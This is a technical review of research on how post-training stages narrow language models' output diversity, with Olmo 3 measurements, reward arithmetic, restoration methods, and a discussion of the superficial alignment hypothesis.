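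Neither measure depends much on word choice. To measure word-level variety, researchers count the distinct words and short word sequences across all the answers and divide by the number expected from random draws, which corrects for length. Answers that keep rephrasing the same content can score high on this measure and low on embedding distance.

### Why a graded reward concentrates the output

Under the exact solution for training with a KL penalty of weight b, a right-or-wrong reward multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(reward / b). A reward model usually gives two acceptable answers different scores, so their probabilities are multiplied by different factors.

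Suppose the starting model gives one acceptable answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, the more common answer scores one point higher, and b is 0.5. Training then multiplies the more common answer's probability by e², or about 7.4, relative to the other's. The ratio becomes about 4.4 (0.6 × 7.4) to 0.4, a split of 92 to 8 percent. With b at 0.25, the split is 99 to 1. If the answers had been scored only on correctness, they would have received the same score and the split would have stayed at 60 to 40.

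Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out that a slight majority among the people who rated the training answers can become a strong preference in the model. In a standard reward model, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 55 percent of raters prefer the first answer, the gap is only about 0.2, but with b at 0.1, training would still turn an even split between the two answers into 88 to 12.

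This arithmetic also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum, but it does not show that right-or-wrong rewards are harmless. Without a KL penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer gets as much reward as one that varies its correct answers. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and gives an example in which equal rewards did not protect variety. When asked to invent a person with a first name, a home city and an occupation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the name Astrid in more than 10 percent of 10,000 attempts. DPO training made the output even less varied, although every output in the required format received a reward of 1, whatever the name. The effect was stronger when the model generated its own training answers during training, since its answers became less varied and so did the training data.

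Even with a penalty, equal rewards only preserve the starting model's mix of correct answers, which may already be lopsided. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the type of penalty partly determines the distribution that training aims for. Their conference abstract lists equal verifiable rewards among the common settings in which this target distribution is concentrated. By this account, better optimization would not fix the narrowing, because the target itself is narrow.

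### Earlier studies blamed different stages

*Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of output variety before and after preference training. According to Skobelev and colleagues, it found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reduced the variety of summaries, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference on instruction following. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) listed low output entropy as a characteristic of RLHF models and added that they can lose the calibration of pretrained models, meaning that the probabilities they assign no longer match how often they are right.

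Later studies disagreed about the cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that O'Mahony and colleagues traced the loss in creative tasks to the reward step in 2024, and that Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing in 2025. Dang and colleagues attributed the loss in reasoning tasks to SFT, while Guo and colleagues found that SFT had little effect on diversity. These studies looked at different tasks, so each finding could be correct for the tasks studied.

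*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang et al., 2025) also offers an explanation for the loss of diversity during SFT. Large networks tend to become overconfident when trained on a limited set of examples, and a reasoning model may likewise settle on a few solutions when its training data cover only some of the possible ones. In experiments with Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K, Dang and colleagues tracked the diversity of final answers, meanings and sequences of arithmetic operations across SFT checkpoints.

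### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Constantinos Karouzos, Xingwei Tan and Nikolaos Aletras designed their 2026 study to separate the effects of each post-training stage. They gave each of the 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints the same prompts from 15 tasks, with about 500 prompts for most tasks, and drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The tasks included summarization, mathematics, programming, story writing and questions about contested values. For the Think models, they deleted the reasoning and measured only the final answer.

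The next table shows how each stage changed the embedding distance, in percentage points of the base model's value, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning on the base model | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so 16 answers from a final model were less diverse than two completely different answers.

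Comparing the models at a matched temperature slightly understates the loss. At the developers' recommended temperature of 1.0, the base model's embedding distance was 0.37.

Word-level variety, by contrast, mostly rose. On story prompts, the final Think model's word-level score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so it told similar stories in more varied language. Its word-level variety rose on 10 of the 15 tasks and fell on two mathematics sets, two programming sets and a set of one-sentence news summaries. Part of the rise may have little to do with creativity, because the score also drops when an answer repeats itself, as base models' answers often do.

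The losses differed greatly between tasks. On news summaries, SFT removed 80 percent of the variety in the Think line and 37 percent in the Instruct line, where DPO removed another 44. On GSM8K, the Instruct line lost 39 percent at SFT, regained 21 points at DPO and then lost 37 points during reinforcement learning. That last drop is the study's clearest case of output narrowing under a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right.

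### Training data or training method?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data influence when the loss occurs. Only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated the roughly 2.3 million reasoning examples in the Think line's SFT data. The Instruct line's 2.2 million examples came from more sources, including several versions of GPT.

The Instruct line, though, started from the Think model after SFT, which had kept 38 percent of the base model's variety. Further SFT on the broader data raised that to 62 percent, so the 38 percent loss in the table is the net result of two SFT stages, the second of which added variety. DPO then cut variety to 39 percent, close to where the Think line already was. The smaller DPO loss in the Think line may mean only that little variety was left to remove.

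The theory of SFT supports the emphasis on data. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the collision probabilities of a model and of its target, meaning the distribution that its training answers come from, can differ by at most

√KL(target, model),

where KL is the divergence between the two distributions. If the divergence is 0.01, the collision probabilities can differ by no more than 0.1. As a model fits its target more closely, its variety must therefore approach the target's, whether it starts above or below. Before fine-tuning on human solutions to programming problems, the four models they tested ranged from 26 percent fewer collisions than the human solutions to 64 percent more, and fine-tuning moved them toward the human level from both sides. SFT on the work of two models should then teach roughly the variety of those two models.

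A model trained on too little data can still produce output that is more or less concentrated than the target. In the analysis, random variation between training runs makes the output more concentrated on average. A systematic error can concentrate it further or spread it out, depending on how the error lines up with the target's most common answers.

The Olmo 3 comparison is inconclusive because the two lines differ in answer format and starting point as well as in data. The released checkpoints also come from only one training run per stage, so they don't show how much the figures would vary between runs.

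Dierking and colleagues ran a more controlled test of the effects of one-sided training data. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions where both answers are reasonable, such as whether to put individual freedom or the group first. They trained models toward one side of each of six cultural values and tested them on unseen questions. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. With each method, the trained side became more dominant as training went on. Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the unseen questions within a small fraction of the first epoch.

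The shift also appeared on topics absent from the training data, in answers the models wrote in their own words, and even when the starting model leaned the other way. Explicit instructions became less effective at steering the models toward the opposing view, so the effect went beyond their default answers. The researchers deliberately chose one-sided training data, so the size of these shifts isn't an estimate of what happens in a commercial model. But the experiment shows that any of the three methods can narrow a model when the data favor one side.

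### Why direct reinforcement learning kept more variety

The six models that skipped SFT and DPO kept 93 percent of the base model's variety on average, and between 71 and 105 percent on individual tasks. This fits the arithmetic of right-or-wrong rewards, but many of these models changed little from the base model. On GSM8K, they answered 50 to 61 percent of questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model, 80 percent for the final Instruct model and 93 percent for the final Think model. On story prompts, a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, and reinforcement learning had not rewarded storytelling.

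The hardest of the six to dismiss is a version that trained for longer on programming. Its first-attempt score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, was 66.5 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for the base model. Its embedding distance on the same problems was slightly higher, at 0.44 against the base model's 0.41. Training without SFT or DPO can therefore greatly improve accuracy without reducing the overall variety of the answers, at least on this test.

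Dang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty cannot leave a model with more variety than it had at the start. The Olmo 3 developers used no such penalty in the Think line, yet embedding distance rose slightly on most tasks during reinforcement learning. The proof covers a simplified choice among a fixed list of options, and embedding distance measures something different, so the two results don't strictly conflict. The gain of about 4 points is also small compared with the 62 that SFT had removed.

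### Fewer mistakes or fewer alternatives?

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually give less varied answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this effect from other losses of diversity, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks whose answers a program can check, and computed the embedding distance once for all 16 answers and once for the correct ones alone. If the correct answers also became more alike, fewer mistakes can't explain the whole loss.

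The table shows both figures for the base model and the final Instruct model. The last column is the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct only | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
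| MATH, algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| IFEval (following format rules) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |

The same calculation for the final Think model gives 65 to 95 percent on every task except HumanEval. The paper reports somewhat lower shares, 83 percent for IFEval and 57 to 64 percent for mathematics. It also reports 38 percent for MBPP, but its published distances imply 62 to 65 percent, so the 38 percent figure is probably the share that comes from removing mistakes.

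HumanEval offers only thin evidence of error removal, though it looks like a clear case. The calculation needs at least two correct answers per problem, and within 16 attempts the base model solved 14 percent of the problems (about 23), compared with 98 percent for the Instruct model. The base model's figure therefore comes from a few problems that were probably among the easiest, while the Instruct model's covers nearly the whole test. Easy problems tend to have one obvious solution, so this mismatch could hide some narrowing.

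A measure of structural variety among working programs also gives mixed results. On MBPP, variety fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in the Instruct model and 0.59 in the Think model. On HumanEval, it was 0.59 in both the base and Instruct models and 0.53 in the Think model.

A real drop in diversity among correct answers isn't always a loss of ability. In mathematics, two correct answers can differ only in how they present the same calculation, and readers lose nothing if the presentation is consistent. Deleting the reasoning also hides some variety, because a Think model could try different methods and then write up the result the same way each time.

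### Where the lost variety matters

Story writing and contested questions have no answer key, so the same split can't be made for them. The Vendi score for stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6, although the judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. A finished model is probably better for someone who wants one story, but it will give fewer distinct ideas to someone who asks for a dozen.

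On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the finished Think and Instruct models both kept only 22 percent of the base model's variety. A separate measure, which uses a classifier to check whether pairs of answers contradict each other, fell from 1.09 to 1.04 in the Think model and to 0.95 in the Instruct model. Values above 1 mean that contradictions outweigh agreement, so the Think model's answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed. However, the measure can't distinguish a range of viewpoints from inconsistency.

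In this study, narrower output rarely reduced the number of problems solved on tasks with checkable answers. On seven of the eight such tasks, the finished models solved about as many problems within 16 attempts as the base model, or more. However, they benefited less from repeated sampling. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score on GSM8K from 56 to 80 percent but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points, partly because the Think model already scored 93 percent.

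The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to trigger common misconceptions. With 16 attempts per question, the base model answered 28.5 percent correctly at least once, compared with 19.3 percent for the final Think model and 19.6 percent for the final Instruct model. With a single attempt, the gap was less than two points. Some of the base model's lead probably comes from varied guessing, but the final models may also be repeating the same misconception. For both final models, the most common of the 16 answers was correct less often than the first answer.

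## Which attempts to restore lost diversity work?

Several methods restore part of the diversity lost in post-training, but no study has shown a full recovery. Dropping the chat format and asking for several answers at once both work without further training, so at least some of the lost diversity is suppressed rather than removed. Raising the temperature did almost nothing in a survey experiment, though it only tested temperatures up to 1. Switching off a reasoning model's reasoning didn't help either. Retraining on broader data recovered about two fifths of the loss in one line of Olmo 3 models, but that diversity may have come from the new data.

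### Raising the temperature

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested the effect of temperature on models that stood in for survey respondents. Each model received a roughly 60-word description of a real participant in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, and had to give that person's answer as a number. The test covered six questions, 12 countries and 10,000 answers. Ziaei measured relative spread, the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the real respondents' answers. Relative spread is 1 when the model's answers vary as much as people's do and 0 when they are all the same.

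The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model had a relative spread of 1.22. SFT under Tulu 3, an openly published post-training recipe, cut it to 0.59, and the later DPO and RLVR stages left it near 0.6. Ziaei then trained the DPO version further on survey answers. Its accuracy rose from 49.7 to 57.9 percent, but its relative spread fell to 0.50. The temperature test used this survey-trained model and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model with the same kind of training.

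| Temperature | Tulu answers changed | Tulu relative spread | Qwen answers changed | Qwen relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.50 | – | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.50 | 3.8% | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 2.7% | 0.50 | 5.0% | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 3.7% | 0.51 | 7.1% | 0.65 |

At temperature 0, a model always gives its most likely answer. At temperature 1, it samples from its unaltered probabilities. If sampling changes only 3.7 percent of the answers, the most likely answer must have a probability of about 96 percent on average. The Tulu model had a nearly fixed answer for each described person, so temperatures up to 1 could add little variety.

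Ziaei acknowledges that the study did not try temperatures above 1, other sampling rules or diversity-seeking prompts on the survey-trained models. Higher temperatures might have restored more diversity. A temperature of 2 replaces the odds between two answers with their square root. If an answer has a probability of 96.3 percent against a single rival, its odds would fall from 26 to 1 to about 5 to 1, and the rival would appear about 16 percent of the time instead of 3.7 percent. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, repeats the common objection that higher temperatures add incoherence faster than novelty, but this matters less when the whole answer is one number.

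More spread doesn't always bring a model's answers closer to people's, though. Ziaei also measured how far, on average, a model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. For Qwen, that distance was 0.73 at every temperature, so its small gain in spread was probably noise.

The result is weak evidence about ordinary post-training, because survey training had already narrowed both models further. In the Countdown puzzle, a temperature of 2 combined with a filter on unlikely tokens recovered much of the lost variety in solutions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites a 2025 paper by Verine and colleagues for the broader claim that sampling temperature cannot recover diversity lost in training, but the Countdown result shows that this is too strong as a general rule.

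Whether raising the temperature helps depends on how lopsided training has made the odds between possible outputs. If they have reached a million to one, a temperature of 2 still leaves them at a thousand to one. Long texts are also harder to diversify this way, because the variety of a set of stories depends heavily on a few choices, such as subject and setting, while a higher temperature makes every word choice more random. To address this, *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes sampling a plan at a temperature of 1.2 and then writing the text at the model's default setting.

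### Removing the reasoning or the chat format

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering narrows the answers of the Olmo 3 Think models. They supplied an empty reasoning section, so that the models answered at once. Embedding distance stayed about as low as with reasoning after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The largest rises were 0.025 on format-following prompts, where post-training had removed 0.153, and 0.046 on stories, where it had removed about 0.34.

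Without the reasoning, accuracy fell by 18 percent on GSM8K and by 32 percent on HumanEval, and the models' summaries of news articles got much worse. On mathematics, answers to the same question contradicted one another more often, although they were no further apart in embedding distance. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the extra contradictions to a wider range of wrong answers.

They conclude that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that removing the reasoning doesn't help. Changing the prompt format has had more success.

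Chat models normally receive each request inside a template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without the template, at a temperature of 1. They sampled ten answers to each of 512 prompts per task and computed embedding distance on six tasks. The bare instruction gave more varied answers in 29 of the 30 comparisons. On one set of short stories, the embedding distance rose from 0.19 to 0.38 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.21 to 0.47 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. (The paper also scores the range of topics in news items and in travel and book recommendations, but many of those scores exceed the maximum that its formula allows.)

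Yun and colleagues then removed the template piece by piece. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones of the same shape made little difference to variety. Plain-text labels for the user and the assistant allowed more variety, but still less than the bare instruction. The dialogue layout therefore seems to reduce variety even without the exact markers from training.

How close the bare instruction comes to the base model is unknown, because Yun and colleagues report no diversity score for any base model. Their accuracy tests offer an indirect clue. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the Tulu 3 data and tested it both ways:

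| Test | Base model (%) | Tuned, with template (%) | Tuned, bare instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 26.2 | 39.4 | 23.9 |
| IFEval (following format rules) | 18.0 | 30.9 | 16.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 25.6 | 16.5 | 30.5 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.9 |

On all four tests, the tuned model with a bare instruction scored closer to the base model than to itself with the template. Dropping the template may therefore add variety partly by bringing back much of the base model's behavior, including its weaker instruction-following. On general requests, a reward model also gave higher scores to answers written with the template, even when it could pick the best of 32.

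Tuning without a template avoided this trade-off. Yun and colleagues trained the same model on plain instructions with no chat markers. Its embedding distance on story prompts was 0.53, compared with 0.42 for the model with the template and 0.55 for the bare instruction. It also scored 43.6 percent on GSM8K and 31.4 percent on IFEval, higher than the model with the template. This method prevents the loss but doesn't repair an already tuned model. Mixing unformatted text into a third of the training data helped only slightly.

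### Asking for variety

Users who can't change the template can still ask the model to be creative. Yun and colleagues tested this on a Llama model. On a task that asks for a sentence containing given words, the request closed nearly all of the diversity gap between the template and the bare instruction. On three story tasks, it closed 9 to 18 percent of the gap.

Asking a model for several answers at once restores more diversity. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a prompt that asks for a set of responses and the probability of each. In creative writing, they report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as with a direct request, and no loss of factual accuracy or safety. They argue that diversity is lost because the people who rate training answers tend to prefer familiar text, so preference training pushes the model toward typical answers.

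A verbalized sampling prompt asks for a list of answers but supplies none, so the variety must come from the model's own weights. This is good evidence that alignment training suppressed the model's diversity rather than removing it. But the method doesn't make separate replies more varied. A model writing a list has the earlier items in its context and can avoid repeating them, while someone who sends the same ordinary request ten times still gets ten similar replies.

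The probabilities stated in verbalized sampling may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks for all the answers. The table shows coverage, the percentage of all acceptable answers that the model gave, on the Simple Questions set with limits of 100 and 1,000 answers.

| Model | Request | Up to 100 answers | Up to 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
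| Llama 8B | all answers | 92.4 | 96.5 |
| Llama 8B | all answers, with probabilities | 93.8 | 97.8 |
| Llama 8B | original verbalized sampling prompt | 89.3 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o | all answers | 92.8 | 94.1 |
| GPT-4o | all answers, with probabilities | 87.2 | 92.2 |

Adding probabilities helped Llama by just over a point and hurt GPT-4o by 2 to 6 points. Most of the benefit on these questions seems to come from asking for a long list. The comparison doesn't cover stories or jokes, where Zhang, Yu and colleagues report their gains.

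Another method is to sample answers from the probabilities a model states. For 2,130 of the survey answers, Ziaei asked GPT-4o how likely each point on the answer scale was for the person described, and drew one answer from the distribution it gave. This raised GPT-4o's relative spread from its usual 0.61 to 1.34, well past the human level. Instructing GPT-4o to answer as one randomly chosen person who fits the description raised it only to 0.68.

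The gain varied widely across questions. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, GPT-4o normally gave the same answer for everyone, although real answers vary. On that question, the stated distributions produced 1.02 times the spread of people's answers. On the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, they produced twice the spread.

Accuracy dropped from 51.2 to 39.5 percent, but some drop is unavoidable. If 60 percent of people give one answer and 40 percent another, always guessing the majority answer is right 60 percent of the time, while drawing answers in the true proportions is right only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The distance between the model's and people's answers is a better measure, and it improved slightly, from 0.63 to 0.57. Ziaei tried this only on GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show whether the survey-trained models could still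 state a realistic distribution.

### Borrowing from another model

Putting parts of the base model back brings larger gains. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) replaced a block of neighboring layers in an instruction-tuned model with the same layers from its base model. To choose the block, the researchers asked for random digits or letters within a given range and picked the block that made the choices most even while keeping at least 90 percent of the tuned model's probability on valid answers. The chosen block had 6 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Qwen2.5-7B and 11 in Gemma-2-9B.

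In creative writing, the restored layers raised diversity, measured by embedding distance, by 42.5 percent on average and lowered a language model judge's quality scores by 2.1 percent. Averaging all the weights of the two models did worse, raising diversity by 27.3 percent and lowering quality by 6.0 percent. On open questions, such as naming an American national park, the restored layers gave more than two and a half times the coverage of correct answers and lowered precision by 1.8 percent. The advantage persisted at a temperature of 1.5 and, on open questions, with verbalized sampling, so the methods can be combined.

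These results are promising, but Zhang, Wang and Soh compare their hybrids with the tuned models, not the base models, so it is unclear how much of the original diversity returned. They also measure their pass@k gains on GSM8K questions where the tuned model's most likely answer was wrong, which favors any altered model.

One of their controls also contradicts the setup. They restored the same number of layers at the end of each network and report a large drop in precision for Qwen. But Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and the block they chose for it (layers 12 to 27, counting from zero) is already the last 16, so the control should have produced the same model.

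The base layers may supply the variety themselves, but the experiment suggests that a small part of the network causes much of the narrowing, since 26 of Llama's 32 layers kept their post-trained weights.

Ziaei tried a simpler form of borrowing, sending about 5 percent of the survey questions to the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rest to the survey-trained Tulu model. Relative spread rose from 0.51 to 0.62, while accuracy fell by 1.3 points. For Nigerian respondents, relative spread rose from 0.13 to 0.36. Ziaei takes the remaining gap as evidence that mixing outputs cannot address the deeper cause of the collapse.

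The small share of questions sent to Qwen explains part of that gap. On the development set, sending 30 percent of the questions to Qwen raised relative spread to 0.94 and kept the answers about as close to people's as before, but accuracy fell by about 6 points. The extra spread is also of doubtful value, because some of it is probably just disagreement between the two models. Ziaei calls Qwen the unaligned model, but it is itself instruction-tuned, and its own answers were much further from people's than Tulu's were.

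### Further training

More training can restore variety or reduce it further, depending on what it rewards. Ziaei trained the Qwen model with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for the answer most common among real respondents and proportionally less for the others. Relative spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

A reward that scores each answer on its own can favor uniformity even when it comes from a varied population. For example, if people split 60 to 40 between two answers, the rewards are 1 and 0.67. A model that matches the split earns 0.87 on average, while one that always gives the majority answer earns 1. To reward variety, training has to score a group of answers together.

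The best evidence that training can restore lost diversity comes from the second SFT stage of the Olmo 3 Instruct line, which retrained the narrowed Think model on broader data. Across tasks, this stage recovered a median of 40 percent of the variety that the first stage had removed.

The gain in diversity from training on broader examples may be new learning rather than recovery, because the examples gave the model varied answers to imitate. Based on Skobelev and colleagues' result on SFT, a model that had never been diverse should improve too. Karouzos and colleagues caution that the gain also reflects what happens when developers retrain a collapsed model.

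Training the base model directly on the Instruct data could separate the two explanations. If it ended with about the same variety as the retrained Think model, the data would be enough to explain the result. Researchers could also compare the answers that returned with the base model's original answers. If some of the original answers returned even though the new data didn't contain them, that would suggest the narrowed model had retained something from the base model.

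In either case, retraining partly reversed the collapse, but the DPO and reinforcement learning that followed removed slightly more variety than the retraining had added.

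## Does the evidence of removal refute the superficial alignment hypothesis?

The main claim of the superficial alignment hypothesis is that nearly all of a model's abilities come from pretraining. The evidence of lost abilities doesn't contradict this, and most of the studies that found losses after reinforcement learning also found that it added little. The evidence does count against one reading of the hypothesis, that post-training takes nothing away, but the researchers who proposed it never claimed that.

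### Three claims that often run together

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the hypothesis to explain why a small amount of fine-tuning had worked so well. The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". People who cite it often take it to mean that post-training adds no capability, removes none, and requires few resources.

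The claim that post-training adds no capability is close to the original wording but omits the word "almost". Zhou and colleagues argue, as a corollary, that if alignment is largely about style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

The paper never states that post-training removes nothing. That idea comes from its phrase about a subdistribution, which seems to describe a harmless change in form that leaves content alone. But a base model can continue a question in many formats, such as an essay, a forum thread or a list of further questions, and a model taught to use only some of them must stop using the others. The same phrase therefore also predicts that the model's output will narrow.

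The corollary doesn't strictly follow from the hypothesis either. A model could have an ability that takes a lot of training to bring out, and one example can be enough to teach a model a new fact. A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, argues that the corollary is false and that this would falsify the hypothesis, however we read its vague wording. That argument works only if the corollary follows from the hypothesis.

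Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, also divide the hypothesis into three claims, none of which concerns losses. Their versions are stronger than the original because they drop the "almost" and require that a few examples saturate a model's performance on a task, whereas Zhou and colleagues required only that a few examples tune the model sufficiently.

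### How far a little data or a prompt can go

LIMA is a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They compared LIMA with commercial assistants on 300 prompts, and human judges rated its answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43 percent of the time. LIMA also usually beat the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

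LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After the researchers added 30 dialogues to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so pretraining must have supplied most of the skill.

These tests measured whether people liked the answers. They included no benchmarks of mathematics, programming or factual recall, and no comparison with the base model, so they could not have detected a lost ability.

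A base model can also behave like an assistant without further training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues found that base and aligned models agree on the most likely next token at most positions. They then wrote one fixed prompt, URIAL, containing a few example answers in an assistant's style. Putting it before every request brought base models much closer to their aligned versions.

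Agreement on most tokens is weaker evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis than it looks, because a few different tokens can change a whole answer. When Zhang and colleagues had a reinforcement-trained model generate about 4 percent of the tokens in its base model's answers, the average answer grew from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens.

### Getting reinforcement learning's gains by sampling

If reinforcement learning only makes a model favor answers it already considered likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with the power distribution. It raises the probability of every complete answer to a power α and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

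p_new(answer) is proportional to p(answer)^α.

Lowering the temperature isn't equivalent, because it sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose a model begins with step A 40 percent of the time and then always finishes the same way. The other 60 percent of the time, it begins with step B and splits evenly among three finishes, so each of those answers has a probability of 20 percent. Setting α to 2 squares the probability of each whole answer. The answer through A gets a weight of 0.16 and the three answers through B get 0.04 each, so the model begins with A 57 percent of the time. A temperature of 0.5 instead squares the probabilities of the first step, which gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 0.36, so the model begins with A only 31 percent of the time.

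Nobody can compute the power distribution directly, because that would require summing over every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it by revising a draft. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then goes back to a random point in the text and rewrites everything after it. The new text is kept or rejected by a rule based on the two versions' probabilities. The model does this ten times before starting the next block. The method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but it uses no training, answer key or outside data.

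The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with a single final answer. The GRPO models had trained on the MATH training problems.

| Base model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
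| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 86 percent of GRPO's gain in both models, and a low temperature alone recovered more than half. Power sampling beat GRPO on HumanEval's programming problems, but the GRPO training had not covered programming. Karan and Du also report gains for a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but this is weaker evidence about base models because its developer had already instruction-tuned it. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler for the same distribution that ran 7 to 40 times faster than the original and matched or beat it in 13 of 16 comparisons.

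Power sampling did much worse when Zhang and colleagues tried it on harder problems. On MATH500, it recovered only 18 to 27 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning in three base models. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, since they measured the gain relative to ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already scored 71 percent with their main model. On AIME problems, power sampling brought no consistent improvement. But it also left more answers unfinished and made more of them end in repetition, so the failure may be partly due to the sampler rather than the base model's ability.

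Their test also shows that sharpening can make a model miss problems it would otherwise solve, even when its weights don't change. In eight runs on MATH500, ordinary sampling solved 408 problems at least once and power sampling solved 400. Only ordinary sampling solved ten of the problems, and only power sampling solved two others. Karan and Du, however, found that power sampling stayed ahead until the two converged at large k, so the effect may depend on the model or the settings.

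### Gains that need more than a change of style

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples per task and found that scores kept rising with more data. They fitted the curves with a power law,

score ∝ D^(1/b),

where D is the number of examples and b depends on the model and task. Under this law every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor. If b were 10, for example, each doubling would raise the score by about 7 percent.

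They also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 examples from GSM8K. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7 percent of the GSM8K problems, and the GSM8K-trained model solved 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using Zhou and colleagues' prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's 84.4 percent of the time and the GSM8K-trained model's only 0.24 percent. Preference judgments of the kind that supported LIMA can therefore favor a model that sounds like an assistant but gets the mathematics wrong.

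When GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type of error, formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more. This is good evidence against the strong claim that Raghavendra and colleagues tested, that a few examples are enough. It is weaker evidence that the added data gave the models new abilities. The base models might already have been able to solve the extra problems on a small fraction of attempts, and Raghavendra and colleagues did not measure how many problems the base models solved when given many attempts.

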